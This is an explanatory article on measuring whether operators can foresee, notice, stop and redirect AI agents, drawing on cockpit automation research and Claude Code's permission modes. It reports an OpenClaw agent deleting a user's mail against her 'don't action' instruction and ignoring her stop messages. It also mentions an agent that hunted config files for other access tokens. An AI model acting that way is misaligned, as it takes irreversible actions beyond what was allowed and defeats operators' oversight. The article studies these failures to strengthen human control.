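# Measuring how much operators can actually steer and predict AI agents

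## What it takes for a person to control an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands or sending email. Its operator is the person who gives it the task and is responsible for supervising it. Agents usually come with controls such as a stop button, a request for approval before a risky action, or a settings page. It is an empirical question whether these controls let the operator foresee, notice and change what the agent does. Researchers have studied this question for decades with pilots and other people who supervise automated machinery, and more recently with users of AI agents.

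Such controls failed in a well-known case in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a chat app. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble before she gave it her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting mail anyway.

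Yue blamed the size of her real inbox, in posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window holds the conversation and everything the agent reads while working. When the window fills up, the software shortens the record so that work can continue. This step, called context compaction, can drop earlier instructions, and Yue reported that it dropped hers. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* instead describes a less precise version of her instruction surviving but no longer restraining the agent. Either way, the instruction was vulnerable because it was only in the chat. OpenClaw also keeps a memory file whose contents survive compaction, but the emails were already gone when the agent promised to record Yue's instruction permanently.

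Yue was watching from her phone. Her screenshots show a command to trash all inbox mail older than 15 February except what was on a keep list, and a note to keep looping until the old mail was gone. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes by hand. Accounts of the damage differ. According to Goldman, the agent deleted the entire inbox. It deleted a huge chunk of the inbox according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, and hundreds of emails according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents.

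OpenClaw did have a stop command that worked from a phone. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the record of a later code change, shows that apart from the typed command "/stop", the software aborted a run only if the whole message was one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. Because "Stop don't do anything" and Yue's other messages contained extra words, the software would have treated them as ordinary conversation. This is an inference from the code, not a published diagnosis, but the timing of the repair supports it. Within days OpenClaw (2026) announced a longer list of stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The first version of the repair had included a check that "do not do that" should *not* stop the agent, presumably because people also write it during normal work. The current help page, OpenClaw's *Chat commands,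 aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists all three of Yue's orders word for word but no longer lists "wait".

On paper, Yue had several ways to restrain the agent: the instruction to ask first, the chat, the stop word, and access to the machine itself. A nominal override is a documented or displayed means of stopping or correcting a system, whether or not it works in use. The stop word was a nominal override, since it would have worked only for a person who knew the list and remembered it while her mail was disappearing. Effective control is the operator's demonstrated ability to foresee, notice and change what the agent does in time to matter. Reading the manual can establish that a nominal override exists, but establishing effective control requires a trial with a person, an agent and a task that resemble the real ones.

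Yue had run a trial, but it misled her because the test inbox was too small to fill the context window. Weeks of good behaviour therefore gave her no evidence of what would happen after compaction. She called it a "rookie mistake". At Mobile World Congress the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford took the case as a warning, asking how others can delegate to agents safely if Meta's head of AI safety has such problems. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, drew the same lesson. The worry is fair, though expertise in AI alignment does not imply knowing one program's list of stop words. A single incident, known mainly from the user's own posts about a young and loosely guarded tool, cannot establish a failure rate, but it does show that several parts of control can fail within a few minutes.

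### How an agent works, and where a person can step in

An agent works in a loop behind the chat interface. A language model reads the record so far and writes the next step. If that step is a tool call (a structured request to run a command or use another program), the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the record. The model then continues from the updated record. A run is the whole sequence that follows from one user request.

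An operator's ordinary message can reach the model only between steps. By default, current versions of OpenClaw pass the message to the model before its next decision, but only after any running tools finish. If a single command contains its own loop, a message asking the agent to hold back would therefore arrive after the loop had finished, however promptly the operator sent it. By contrast, the software acts on an abort command directly, without relying on the model to comply.

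With a permission prompt, the agent asks a person to approve a single action before taking it. When software enforces the prompt, it blocks the tool call until the person answers, and compacting the conversation cannot remove that block. Software did not enforce Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", so it depended on the model keeping it in context and obeying it.

Approval prompts have weaknesses of their own. The operator can judge only what the prompt displays, and OpenClaw's prompts could in some cases show misleading text that hid part of the command that would run. The February release that widened the stop phrases also fixed this. The meaning of a key can also depend on what the agent is doing. In GitHub's Copilot, pressing Esc once denies a request if a permission dialog is open. If the agent is working, the first press only shows a reminder, and a second press within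 half a second stops the operation. But if further prompts are waiting in a queue, the second press removes the latest of those instead. Pilots have made similar mistakes for decades, giving a command that would have been right in another mode.

Many agents also start subagents, which take on parts of the task and may keep running if a stop reaches only the main agent. OpenClaw's "/stop" ends the subagents along with the main run and reports how many it stopped. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, Ctrl+C cancels the current generation, but to kill all background subagents the user must press a different key combination twice within three seconds. An agent may also leave ordinary programs running. OpenClaw's help page tells users to end these by asking the agent to issue a kill command, which works only if the agent is still following requests.

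### The operator as a supervisor

Engineers call the operator's side of this work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, instead of acting directly. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied people in charge of remotely operated machines, divided the job into five functions: planning what the system should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened. Yue did all five that evening. She planned a clean-up, put it into a one-sentence instruction, followed the run on her phone, tried to intervene by message and then did so by hand, and learned how a large inbox can affect an instruction.

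How much a person must do to control an agent depends on the agent's design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sets out five roles for the user, ordered by how much the agent does on its own.

| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and does not act until the user invokes it or approves | Plan and run the whole task |
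| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and the work, or take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, ask for changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply passwords, approve or refuse |
| Observer | Plans and does everything | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

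Each role calls for a different kind of control. Collaborators have to understand half-finished work well enough to take it over. Consultants may be unable to take over, so they have to put corrections into words and rely on the agent to apply them properly. Approvers judge one action at a time, and the essay warns of "meaningless rubber stamping" by people who have stopped paying attention. An observer's control depends almost entirely on spotting trouble in the logs early enough for the off-switch to be useful. Below, "operator" means the human in any of the five roles, although the essay also allows for AI users.

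The essay mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Yue's case complicates this, because a person's role partway through a run may differ from the one the developer intended. Her instruction made her something close to an approver. Once the agent had lost the instruction, she was in effect an observer, though nobody had decided on that, and the only off-switch she could get to work was out of reach.

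The essay proposes a test with a related gap. It measures how much an agent needs a person, but not what a person could do about an agent that needs no help and is heading toward an unwanted outcome. In the test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user joins in, at first only approving and refusing, then giving feedback, with more involvement each round until the agent passes. The amount of help in the passing round determines the agent's level of autonomy.

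### What counts as effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, March 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The measure of effectiveness is "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system's operation.

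Gaube and colleagues describe three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, they correct the system only where it is wrong, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone. An operator who keeps interrupting an agent that is working well can make the result worse, and the Knight Institute essay makes the same point about users intervening in material too complex for them to follow.

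To intervene, on this account, an overseer also needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough causal influence to carry it out. Yue had the understanding by 6:01, but she gained the influence only when she reached the Mac mini. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. That possibility is awkward because European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

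Defining effectiveness by reduced harm emphasizes the right thing, but the definition is hard to apply to one operator and one agent because most runs do no serious harm. A run may end well because the operator caught a mistake, or because the agent made none while the operator wasn't paying attention. An agent can also depart from what its operator wanted without harming anyone, for example by filing every message under a sensible but useless heading. To find out whether a person has control, and where it fails if they do not, evaluators have to test the abilities that control requires.

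Controlling an agent has six requirements, which form a rough chain. The operator has to *know the agent's current state*. Yue apparently did not know that compaction had taken place. OpenClaw's "/status" command would have shown her how full the context was, but only if she had thought to run it. The operator also has to *predict* what the agent will do, and the test inbox had given Yue false confidence about that. She did *notice* the deletions while they were still happening, which many operators with an agent running in the background do not manage. She then had to *stop* the agent, which she failed to do by phone and had to do by hand.

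*Redirecting* an agent is harder than stopping it, because the work has to continue in a different way. Yue would have needed the agent to go back to suggesting deletions without making them, and to keep doing so after the next compaction. The steps are only loosely linked here, since a person can stop an agent without having predicted anything, while a good correction usually depends on knowing what the agent is doing and why. The last step is to *affect the outcome*, which can be judged only by comparing the inbox after Yue killed the processes with the inbox as it would have been if she had never looked at her phone.

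## What the cockpit experiments found

Airline pilots were supervising automation decades before people began supervising AI agents. In a glass cockpit, where computer screens replace many of the old dials, the crew can enter a route before takeoff and let the aircraft fly most of it. Airlines train and examine these pilots on the equipment, and the controls are within reach. If pilots sometimes cannot tell what the automation is doing, or cannot make it stop, carelessness and inexperience probably don't fully explain it.

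### How an aircraft changes its own mode

The core of this automation is the flight management system, linked computers that help the crew plan and navigate, and that can steer the aircraft along its path. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) used a survey, observations of training and a simulator experiment to study how pilots work with the system on the Boeing 737-300.

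Pilots instruct the system in two places. They use a keyboard with a small screen to enter a planned flight as a sequence of targets. They use a separate panel of knobs and buttons to set a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and to choose how the aircraft should pursue it. Short labels on another display show what the system is currently set to do.

Each of those labels names a mode, a state that determines how the system behaves and what a given command will do. In vertical speed mode, for example, the aircraft climbs at the rate the pilot has set. A mode error occurs when someone gives a command that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods illustrate this with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. If the pilot selected a lower altitude when that aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude it had been set to reach, the selection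 also put it into a mode that cut the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits in the flight plan. The pilot apparently did not know the aircraft was that close, and the crew worked out what had happened only ten seconds before impact.

Psychologists first described mode errors in people using word processors and similar devices, which changed mode only when the user did something. The flight management system can also change mode without a direct instruction from the operator, which is called an uncommanded mode change. It does this when it reaches a target, such as the altitude at the end of a climb, and to protect the aircraft. If a pilot in vertical speed mode asks for too steep a climb and the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system switches to level change mode to keep the speed safe. The rate of climb may then change sharply even though no one has touched the controls.

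Such moments can produce an automation surprise, in which automation does something its operator did not expect. Earl Wiener, who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the late 1980s, said the most common questions in glass cockpits were what the system is doing, why it did that, and what it will do next. About 55 percent of his respondents with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. Mode awareness is the ability to answer such questions about the system's modes: which one it is in, what that implies, and which comes next.

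Sarter and Woods sent a similar survey to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and asked for detailed descriptions of surprises. Only 135 replied, and pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, but their accounts show how the trouble arises. One crew's aircraft stayed level after reaching the point where it should have begun its descent. The crew eventually realised that they had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer from 31,000 feet after air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. Meanwhile, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the system descended at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and brought the aircraft to its maximum speed. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes the pilots had not commanded, most often when the system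 switched out of vertical speed mode as a protection.

### Twenty pilots on a flight to San Francisco

Surveys can reveal only the gaps that pilots know they have. To find the others, Sarter and Woods built the trouble spots from the survey and the training sessions into one simulated flight of about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, on a 737-300 trainer with working cockpit displays but no motion. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft.

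An instructor sat in the second seat and also acted as air traffic control, while an observer behind them took notes and introduced failures. Some probes were events, such as a new clearance or the loss of a radio signal. Others were questions about what the system would do next or how the pilot would handle a situation. The experimenters asked these during quiet stretches, without pausing the simulation. They also told the pilots not to hurry, which made the flight easier than a real one in that respect.

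Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, building a holding pattern or setting up an instrument landing. But on seven less routine tasks, more than 14 pilots showed some deficiency.

One of these was leaving approach mode, which steers the aircraft down two radio beams toward the runway. After the aircraft has locked onto both beams, a pilot can leave the mode only by pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, retuning a radio, or switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, the displays that show pilots where to steer. Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. Six pilots expected a second press of the approach button to cancel the mode.

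Pilots had already met this problem in service. In the earlier survey, one crew on final approach was suddenly told to hold their altitude and turn left. They tried two other modes, but neither would engage, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems. That worked, but Sarter and Woods point out that there is no time for failed attempts if the instruction is meant to prevent a collision.

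Pilots also had trouble predicting the system's behavior. Only one of the 20 could give the whole sequence of mode indications during the takeoff roll. Five named the two most important ones, twelve named one of those, and three named neither. Five knew the altitude at which the system makes its go-around mode available during a landing.

Late in the flight, the experimenters switched off the glideslope, the beam that guides the aircraft's descent. Its pointer and the steering bars vanished from a display the pilots were already looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although the experimenters did not time this precisely. A missing pointer is a poor alarm because pilots have to notice its absence while doing other work.

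Experience helped, though not evenly. At least once during the flight, five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots were treating the machine like a colleague who would hear the new altitude and understand that the aircraft should go there. None of the trainees could say what happens if the pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, and five of the experienced pilots couldn't either, even though survey respondents had reported this uncommanded change more often than any other.

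Such gaps remained after a thousand hours partly because pilots can usually avoid the features they don't understand. They rely on a few familiar methods and, when things get complicated, switch from the keyboard to the simpler panel of knobs. Situations that would expose a wrong belief are rare, and the displays give little feedback when they occur. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Sarter and Woods concluded that some pilots were overconfident, which would also make surveys understate the problem.

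### The throttles that come forward again

The question about abandoning a takeoff concerns the most basic control in the cockpit, the thrust levers. During takeoff, the autothrottle can move these levers for the pilot. It starts in a mode labelled N1, after a measure of engine speed, and pushes the levers forward until the engines reach takeoff thrust. When the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle switches to a mode labelled THR HOLD, and the levers then stay where the pilot puts them.

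Just before the takeoff clearance, the experimenters asked each of the twenty pilots how to abort at 40 knots. Sixteen said to pull the throttles back, apply reverse thrust and brake, but left out disconnecting the autothrottle. At 40 knots the autothrottle is still in N1 mode, so it would have advanced the levers again toward takeoff power while the crew was trying to stop. Above 64 knots the same answer would have been fine. This is a mode error that arises because the autothrottle changes mode without a command from the pilot, who has only a few seconds on the runway to tell the two conditions apart.

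The experimenters then asked the sixteen pilots directly about the autothrottle. Three saw that they had missed a step. Two others weren't sure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Four pilots had already disconnected it in their first answer. One of these four did so only because he believed it was standard procedure, and he did not know what would happen otherwise, but his answer would still have stopped the aircraft. A well-chosen procedure can produce the right result without the person understanding why, as long as they remember it and the situation is the one it was written for.

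The researchers judged that 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle works during takeoff. Another three could describe its modes correctly but had not used that knowledge when they answered. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. Those three pilots would have passed an exam that asked them to explain the system.

Pulling back the throttles is the experiment's clearest example of an override that exists but does not hold. The levers move and thrust begins to fall, so the pilot has good reason to turn to the next task. But the autothrottle still has its instruction to set takeoff thrust and continues to carry it out. When a pilot presses the approach button a second time, by contrast, nothing happens, so the pilot at least finds out that the command has failed. A test that checked only whether pulling the levers reduces thrust would miss the throttle failure, which comes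 a moment later, so anyone testing an override has to keep watching after it appears to have worked.

The pilots only described what they would do, and none of them aborted a takeoff. Some argued in the debriefing that a pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them start to move and might hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, arguing that people who do not expect the levers to return are unlikely to be ready for it. A real crew also has a second pilot who might catch the omission, whereas the instructor in the experiment was not there to help. The figure of sixteen in twenty therefore measures what these pilots knew to do, at one airline and on one type of aircraft, rather than how often real aborted takeoffs go wrong.

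### Looking at a mode and missing it

Sarter and Woods had shown that pilots lose track of modes, but the remedy depends on why. Airlines can train pilots to scan the displays better if they fail to look at the mode labels, but this won't help much if they look and don't grasp what a label implies. In *What's it doing now?*, a Boeing presentation, Mumaw (2000) described an experiment designed to separate the two causes. The team, which included Sarter, came from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois.

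Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, took part in a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They used real checklists and procedures while equipment recorded where they looked, and afterwards they took a test on the automation. The flight included a runway change, new altitude restrictions and the loss of the glideslope. At several points, the experimenters also replaced a correct mode label on the displays with a wrong one to see whether the pilot would notice. This kind of experiment is a seeded-event test, in which experimenters plant a known fault or dangerous action and record whether the operator catches it.

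The team reported in 2007 that pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the labels showing what the automation was set to do. The pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system made on its own.

One of the planted events recreated the situation that had caught out the 737 crew in the survey. While the aircraft was cruising, the experimenters put it into a mode that would keep it level when it reached the planned start of its descent. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the twenty pilots had the correct mode in place by that point. Of the other sixteen, nine had looked at the label for the wrong mode and done nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and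 could not explain the failure. An eye tracker cannot show whether the nine looked at the label without taking it in or read it and misjudged what it meant.

Other research suggests that these pilots were not unusual. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a review for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, cites a Boeing finding that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box on the display marks each one. Many of those changes are routine, and missing an expected one may do no harm. A simulator experiment reported in 1995 provides stronger evidence of a problem. Researchers changed the mode controlling the aircraft's vertical path without any command from the pilots, and 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path, although the displays showed each change in the normal way.

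Reports from real flights describe similar events. In 2007 the captain of a Boeing 737-700 was turning to an assigned heading when the aircraft hit turbulence from another plane. The system dropped out of the mode that was steering the turn, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft was about 70 degrees off course by the time air traffic control intervened. In another case that year, a first officer wiping down the cockpit with a damp cloth knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. The crew found out when an altitude alarm sounded.

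Part of the difficulty may lie in the number and obscurity of the modes, and designers can reduce both. A typical airliner of the time had about 25 modes. Boeing presented a possible successor with seven, whose labels, such as "CLIMB", would show the pilot directly what the aircraft was doing. Since 2006, US rules have also called for manufacturers to consider known causes of confusion, such as neighbouring knobs that feel alike. But change has been slow. According to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 paper on what medicine can learn from aviation, decades of accident investigations and advocacy passed before policymakers and manufacturers accepted that safe flight required investment in people as well as technology.

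### Nagoya and San Francisco

In April 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed on its approach to Nagoya, Japan, after its pilots pushed the nose down while the autopilot was raising it. The autopilot was in go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. On many aircraft a hard push would have disconnected the autopilot, but European regulators had rejected that feature. They held that pilots should be able to interfere with the automation only by deliberately switching it off.

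According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, the pilots' push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down. Meanwhile, the autopilot was gradually turning the whole horizontal tail surface toward its limit in the opposite direction. When the pilots finally disconnected the autopilot, that surface stayed in place, and the elevators were too weak to overcome it. The flight recorder showed that the crew did not reset the tail surface by hand.

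The disconnect control stopped the autopilot as intended. To recover the aircraft, though, the pilots by then also had to undo what the autopilot had already done. An aborted takeoff at 40 knots fails in the opposite way, because the automation keeps working after the pilot believes they have overruled it. In March 1996 the European authorities dropped their requirement as a direct result of the Nagoya findings. The rule had some justification, since an autopilot that gives way to any firm push can also disconnect when nobody intends it. But under the rule, the crew's natural reaction made matters worse for as long as they kept it up.

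Nineteen years later, on 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the sequence in its report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel, the autopilot started a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

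During the 737's takeoff roll, the hold mode allows a pilot's throttle changes to last, but on the Asiana flight a similar mode meant that neither the crew nor the automation was controlling the speed. At 500 feet the aircraft was at the right speed, but it was slowing quickly with its engines still at idle. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, yet did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

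The crew also came close to restoring automatic speed control without knowing it. The NTSB's slides from its meeting on the crash show that the pilot flying called for the flight directors to be switched off. If both had been off at the same moment, with the autopilot already disconnected, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed. The crew followed an informal practice, not mentioned in Boeing's 777 manuals, of turning them off and then switching one back on, but the two were never off together. Nobody in the cockpit had reason to connect the timing of the two switches with speed control.

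Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the unintended loss of automatic speed control, but also the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their late decision to abandon the landing. It also listed contributing factors, including fatigue, training, communication and complex automation that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not explained properly, which "increased the likelihood of mode error". The crew could still have read the airspeed or pushed the throttles forward earlier, but the automation gave them a reason to think they didn't need to.

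### How often pilots are surprised, and how much it matters

Accident reports describe flights that went badly wrong, so they cannot show how common surprises are. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to find out in *Automation surprise*, and De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the same answers further in *Models of Automation Surprise*. On average, a pilot had about three automation surprises a year. The median respondent flew 28 flights a month, so the rate was very roughly one surprise per hundred flights.

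Few of these surprises had serious effects. In 90 percent of cases, they did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. One respondent, or 0.5 percent, reported damage to the aircraft. The researchers estimated from the frequency and severity of the surprises that about once every three years a pilot would have one serious enough to report.

These figures are much more reassuring than those from the simulators, but the survey measured something different. Pilots were asked about the last time they had wondered what the automation was doing. Of those who answered the relevant question, 89 percent had discovered the surprise themselves, 7 percent learned of it from an alerting system and 5 percent from the other pilot. These are percentages of the surprises that pilots became aware of, not of all the automation's unexpected actions, so a harmless mode change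 that nobody noticed would not be counted. Participation was also voluntary, and the answers depended on memory.

De Boer and Dekker asked whether surprises come mainly from trusting automation too much or from not understanding it. They favoured the second explanation, partly because 59 percent of the pilots said their trust had not changed after the event. That evidence seems weak, because someone who trusts a system too much might also go on trusting it after a surprise. Although 63 percent of the pilots named a system malfunction as a cause, De Boer and Dekker argue that certified aircraft equipment rarely breaks, so most of these "malfunctions" were probably systems working as designed in ways the pilot had not understood. Their explanation fits what happened in the simulators, but they did not check the individual events and called for further research that would.

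Automation still seems to have benefited aviation overall. It reduces errors from fatigue, and Sarter and Woods themselves wrote that it had made flying more precise and efficient. Fatal accidents also became far rarer as automation spread, falling from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (2025). The paper credits training, and engines, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved over those years, so the figures do not isolate automation's contribution. But they would be hard to explain if mode confusion had killed more people than automation saved. Even after the Asiana crash, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, told reporters that "automation has made aviation safer" (Military Aerospace, *NTSB*, 2014). He added that the crew had relied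 on systems whose interactions they did not fully understand.

A fleet can be very safe even if many of its pilots would mishandle a particular event, as long as that event is rare. Most flights stay within the routine that pilots and machines handle well. When something surprising happens, there is usually enough height and time to sort it out, and a second pilot or a controller may help. The accident rate measures how well the whole system works, including the machinery. It is a poor measure of how many pilots would leave the autothrottle connected at 40 knots, because hardly any of them ever have to abandon a takeoff at that speed.

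## Knowing what state the agent is in

The pilots in the simulators had a fixed set of modes to learn, with labels on a display. For an AI agent, the equivalent information is spread over settings, files and the operator's messages, and there may be no display that shows it all together.

### The modes of an AI agent

Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, point out that each component of a system can be in only one of its modes at a time. A complex system has several components, so its status at any moment is a vector listing the active mode of each. For an agent, this vector has at least six entries. Most of the examples below come from Claude Code, whose behaviour Anthropic documents in detail.

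| Part of the state | Possible values | Can it change without the operator's command? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission setting | Ask before most actions; edit files freely; let a second model review actions; skip almost all checks | Yes. An administrator can switch a setting off during a run |
| Planning or acting | Propose changes only; carry them out | Normally no, though the operator can approve a plan by mistake |
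| Tools and credentials | Web access, email, passwords, access tokens | Yes. Tokens expire, and an agent may find others |
| Instructions in context | "Ask first"; the rules of a project | Yes. Compaction can remove them, and opening a file can load new ones |
| Model in use | The model doing the work; the model reviewing it | Yes, for the reviewing model, which has a fallback |
| Subagents running | None, one or several | Yes. The main agent can start them |

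The permission setting is the closest match to a cockpit mode. Claude Code has six permission modes, and a terminal session displays the current one in a status bar. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, a running session leaves auto mode and displays a notice when an administrator's ban on that mode reaches it. Another automatic change resembles an aircraft's protection against flying too slowly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent stops and returns the decision to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

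An update can even change the mode an agent starts in. Since a recent version, terminal sessions start in auto mode on every subscription plan unless a setting or an organisation's policy prevents it. On some plans, they used to start in a mode that asks for permission. Someone who installs the update and changes nothing else may then have an agent that asks far less often, and the only explanation they get is a notice at the top of the first session.

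The effect of Shift+Tab, which changes the setting, depends on the agent's progress. In plan mode, where the agent researches and proposes changes, pressing it normally leaves the mode. Once the agent has presented its plan for approval, pressing it approves the plan, and the agent starts editing. An operator who tries to leave plan mode a second too late can therefore approve the plan by mistake. The mode's label can also mislead. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but it does not do so in terminal sessions where the user has made the setting that skips permission checks available.

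Credentials are harder to keep track of, since an agent may have access to more than anyone meant to give it. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Changing one part of the state can also change another. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code discards certain broad permissions the user granted earlier, such as blanket approval for shell commands, because they would let the riskiest actions bypass the classifier.

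### Comparing the agent with the operator's picture of it

Asaf Degani developed a way to work out on paper where a person will go wrong, which a list of modes does not show. The method came partly from an accident he nearly had. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for some ten miles. The car had no light to show that cruise control was engaged, and he forgot about it. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting to coast. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

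Drawing the system as states joined by arrows exposes the fault. Cruise control can be on with no speed set, or it can be engaged while the driver overrides it with the accelerator. The switches are in the same position in both states. When the driver lifts his foot, the car keeps slowing down in the first state, but in the second it slows to the set speed and holds it. Even a driver who understands cruise control perfectly can't tell which will happen unless he remembers what he did earlier. Andre and Degani rule out relying on memory because they think a display should supply that information.

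Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann later developed this kind of analysis into a general procedure, which they published as *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* in 2002. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Draw the machine's states, with an arrow for each event that moves it from one to another.
2. Draw the user's model in the same way, using only what the manual, the training and the display provide.
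3. Start both drawings in matching states and run them together, applying the same events to each.
4. Look for pairs of states that disagree. Look also for events that change the machine but are missing from the user's model, and for changes the user expects that the machine cannot make.

Suppose an agent is tidying a mailbox, and its operator has told it in the chat to ask before deleting anything. The agent has two states. It asks while the rule is in its context, and it acts without asking once compaction has removed the rule. The operator has never heard of compaction, so their model of the agent includes only the first state, and they still expect it to ask after the rule is gone.

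| Event | The agent | The operator's model | The next time the agent selects a message to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator gives the rule | Asks first | Asks first | The agent asks, as expected |
| Operator approves one deletion | Asks first | Asks first | The agent asks, as expected |
| Compaction drops the rule | Acts alone | Asks first | The agent deletes it, and the operator expected a question |
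| Operator repeats the rule | Asks first | Asks first | The agent asks, as expected |

The models diverge at the third event, but the difference isn't visible until the agent next finds something to delete. Repeating the rule would make them match again, but the operator has no reason to repeat it, because in their model the rule still applies. This seems to be roughly what happened to Summer Yue's inbox.

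Telling operators about compaction only partly solves the problem. They would know that compaction sometimes keeps a rule and sometimes loses it, but if the screen reports only that compaction took place, they can't tell which happened. The designer has to display which instructions survived or make sure that they all do.

Claude Code's "/context" command shows which files of standing rules have loaded, but it would not show whether a rule typed into the chat is still there. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules in a project's main instruction file reload after compaction. Rules attached to particular files or subfolders do not, because they enter the conversation only when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction then replaces them, along with the rest of the conversation, with a summary. Two rules that a user wrote in the same kind of file can therefore differ in whether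 they survive compaction. The model may still fail to follow a rule that has been reloaded.

### Measuring what the operator knows

Degani's comparison can show that a design could mislead operators, but finding out how many it does mislead requires testing people. The best-known technique for this is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s to evaluate fighter cockpits. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot foresee, blanks the displays, asks about the current situation, and checks the answers against the simulator's records. The questions cover three levels of what Endsley calls situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

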